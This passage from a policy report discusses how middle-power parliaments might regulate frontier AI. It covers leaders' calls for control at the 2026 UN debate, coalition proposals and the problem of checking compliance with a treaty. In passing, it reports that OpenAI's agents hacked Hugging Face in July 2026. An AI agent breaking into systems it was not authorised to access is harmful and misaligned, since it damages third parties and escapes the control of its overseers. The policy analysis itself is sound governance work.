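If the code works that way, a small country benefits from European rules without passing any. If it doesn't, the country needs its own rules, but it can keep costs down by copying other countries' definitions and incident forms. It could then differ only on national matters, such as which of its hospitals and power stations need extra protection.

### What leaders asked for at the UN

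Leaders of countries without a frontier AI developer were unusually vocal about AI at the UN General Assembly in September 2026. Of the 194 speakers in its annual debate, 128 raised the subject, compared with five in 2022, according to Global Issues' *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026). More delegations discussed AI than climate change or human rights.

On 21 September, the day before the debate opened, leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The Norwegian prime minister and the Finnish president and prime minister head the list of leaders, which also includes those of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. None of the 20 countries hosts a frontier developer. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control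 call* that the number of countries had reached 21 a day later.

The signatories asked companies for safety protocols that include mandatory pre-release testing by evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together when models pass certain capability thresholds.

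The request for testing is addressed to companies, but only a legislature can make testing mandatory. Many of the leaders who signed it were asking for something their own countries' laws did not require. Members of their parliaments can cite those signatures to press the government on when it will introduce a bill requiring testing.

People's Daily Online's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that President Macron of France wanted every region to have its own computing power and models and be able to audit the systems it uses, rather than rely on "a handful of private actors". President Lula of Brazil accused technology companies of racing ahead without ethical limits and bypassing the UN and its scientific panel. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, was more concerned about who would benefit from AI, and offered to set up a global AI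 hub to work on problems such as health and food security.

Anthony Albanese of Australia said the UN's mission could not be "subcontracted to the world's richest companies", according to Global Issues' *Australia urges global cooperation on climate, AI checks and international law* (2026). He had also called for the United States and China to agree to a pact like the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Australia is campaigning for a seat on the Security Council, which gave him another reason to speak up for middle-sized countries.

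Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI in his speech, People's Daily Online reports. At a Security Council meeting on 23 September, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned against letting international dialogue drift towards global governance. However, the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) also mentions a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. Washington therefore seems to object to a world body with authority over American companies, rather than to every agreement.

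The company heads who spoke at the Council took positions closer to those of the 20 countries than to Trump's. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed systems that would let states assess frontier models and verify commitments, and OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for common standards and fast incident reporting, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had hacked in July, suggested making companies share the full records of what their agents do. All three have commercial interests here, since a single standard is cheaper for a large developer than many different ones, and openness suits a company that hosts other people's models. But their statements are on the record, so a committee can quote them if the companies later oppose a similar national law.

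### Proposals for middle powers to act together

A middle power is a country that has real economic or regional influence but is not a superpower. At Davos in January 2026, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, argued that democratic middle powers could work together against the breakdown of the world order. In *A 'Middle Power Coalition' and Why This Has Become a Global Necessity*, a brief for the Brussels think tank CEPS, Emerson (2026) calls for the EU and its members to play a major part in this cooperation.

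According to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, Canadian AI experts have proposed a middle-power coalition for AI safety, and some think Canada could lead it. But at the June G7 summit, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition, and Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney reportedly agreed that the US could lead one. A coalition without the US could speak more freely, but it would have no authority over most frontier AI developers.

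Other proposals are about building AI instead of restraining it. Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* suggests that "bridge powers" pool specialist data, computing and research to reach the frontier themselves. The Chatham House paper *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues for national strategies to influence, develop and use AI in line with each country's interests.

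Brookings doubts that any coalition could match American spending, citing an estimate of almost $286 billion in private US investment in AI in 2025. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) also considers independence unattainable and prefers small partnerships between countries with complementary strengths. If the Oxford plan did succeed, some parliaments would gain jurisdiction over a frontier developer, but they would also have a financial reason to oversee it leniently.

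*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* makes the most drastic proposal, an agreement under which middle powers would jointly deter anyone, including superpowers, from building superintelligence. It argues that middle powers have little control over the extinction risk that superpowers might create.

The policy writer Anton Leicht is the main critic of such plans. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he discusses a paper with the same aim by Conjecture and ControlAI, which has campaigned among Canadian lawmakers. He calls the paper honest about what success would take, which in his reading includes threatening to sabotage an ally's digital infrastructure. But he thinks the plan could not work, because every member would gain by leaving the coalition and there is no way to back out gradually.

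Leicht's wider criticism also applies to milder plans. He expects that if a European rule seriously burdened a developer, the US government would help the developer and Europe would give way for fear of retaliation. He also argues that foreign attempts to govern American companies make AI safety less popular in the United States. He thinks middle powers should concentrate on what they control, such as defending against AI misuse and supporting workers whose income moves to companies abroad.

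Events in 2026 only partly support Leicht's account. Trump's speech fits it well, but OpenAI sent an executive to Sydney and endorsed a legal duty to report incidents, so companies do sometimes respond to a middle power. OpenAI did this voluntarily, though, after an embarrassing breach, and Leicht's doubt is about rules that a company resists. The European Commission has had its enforcement powers only since August, so it is too early to tell whether they would survive a serious dispute.

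If Leicht is right, parliaments still need expert advice, but more on how models can affect a power grid or a labour market and less on training thresholds. Defending hospitals against AI-enabled attacks and retraining workers depend on national budgets and laws, which parliaments control much more fully than they control AI developers in California.

Schwab and colleagues take a position between Leicht and the coalition's supporters. They accept that middle powers acting alone cannot write treaties that bind frontier developers, but think these countries can close gaps in their own laws and develop the practical parts of a future agreement, such as shared incident categories.

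### Ratifying an agreement and checking compliance

A member of parliament voting on a treaty about frontier AI would have to understand what it restricts and how anyone would notice a violation. A promise not to train models above a certain size is easier to check than most, because very large training runs need many advanced chips and a lot of electricity. Inspectors could count the chips and compare a company's records with its power use. Using a finished model internally leaves much less physical evidence, so inspectors checking a promise about that use would have to rely heavily on the company's own logs.

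The size limit also goes out of date. Forecasts for the EU's threshold suggest that a treaty with a fixed number could soon restrict far more models than intended. It could also miss a smaller model with dangerous abilities. A treaty might therefore let a council of member states adjust the limit. Before ratifying such a treaty, parliament would have to decide whether to be bound by later changes it never votes on.

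Proposals differ on who would do the checking. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. It also proposes domestic regulation and an agreement on advanced chips. It acknowledges that these measures will not all be adopted at once and recommends gradual steps.

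*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives the leading role to the United States and China, which would each verify compliance independently. They would also be the first members of the governing council, which the draft keeps small so that it can act quickly. This might well be the most realistic kind of agreement, since most of the developers are in those two countries. But the Canadian or Kenyan parliament would have to ratify it knowing that its government might have no seat on the council and no evidence of its own about compliance.

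The nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which Albanese used as a comparison, requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspections, while the five recognised nuclear powers open only the sites they volunteer. An AI treaty with the same design would require inspections of data centres in Australia but allow them in California only where the United States agreed. Members should therefore check where inspections would take place before they assess the inspectors' skills.

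Shared inspectors could supply much of the technical knowledge that parliaments lack. Most countries in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have no weapons laboratory and rely on the IAEA to check whether others comply. The table contains rough judgments of how far the same arrangement would help with AI.

| What parliament needs to know | When | Could shared inspectors answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Which companies and models the treaty covers | Before ratification | Mostly |
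| Which violations inspectors would probably miss | Before ratification | Yes, if they may say so publicly |
| What domestic companies and data centres must accept | Before ratification | No, this needs national lawyers |
| Whether any country or company refused access | Every year | Yes |
| Whether the limits still match what models can do | Every year | Partly, with help from evaluators |
| Whether to stay in after a violation | When it happens | No, this is a political decision |

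A parliament may not act on what inspectors find, even if the inspectors are good. On 7 March 2003, the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. The House of Commons voted for war 11 days later. Members had to weigh the inspectors' published finding against their own government's intelligence claims, most of which they could not examine. A parliament could face much the same problem in a dispute about a secret AI training run.

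Parliament has the most influence before it ratifies the treaty or passes the law that implements it. It can use that law to require the minister to send members the inspectors' yearly report within a month, with a list of refused inspections and any objections the government raised. It can also ask for a fixed share of the inspectors to come from countries without a frontier developer. Those countries would then have people who had inspected the companies firsthand and could later advise a committee at home, as far as their confidentiality duties allowed.
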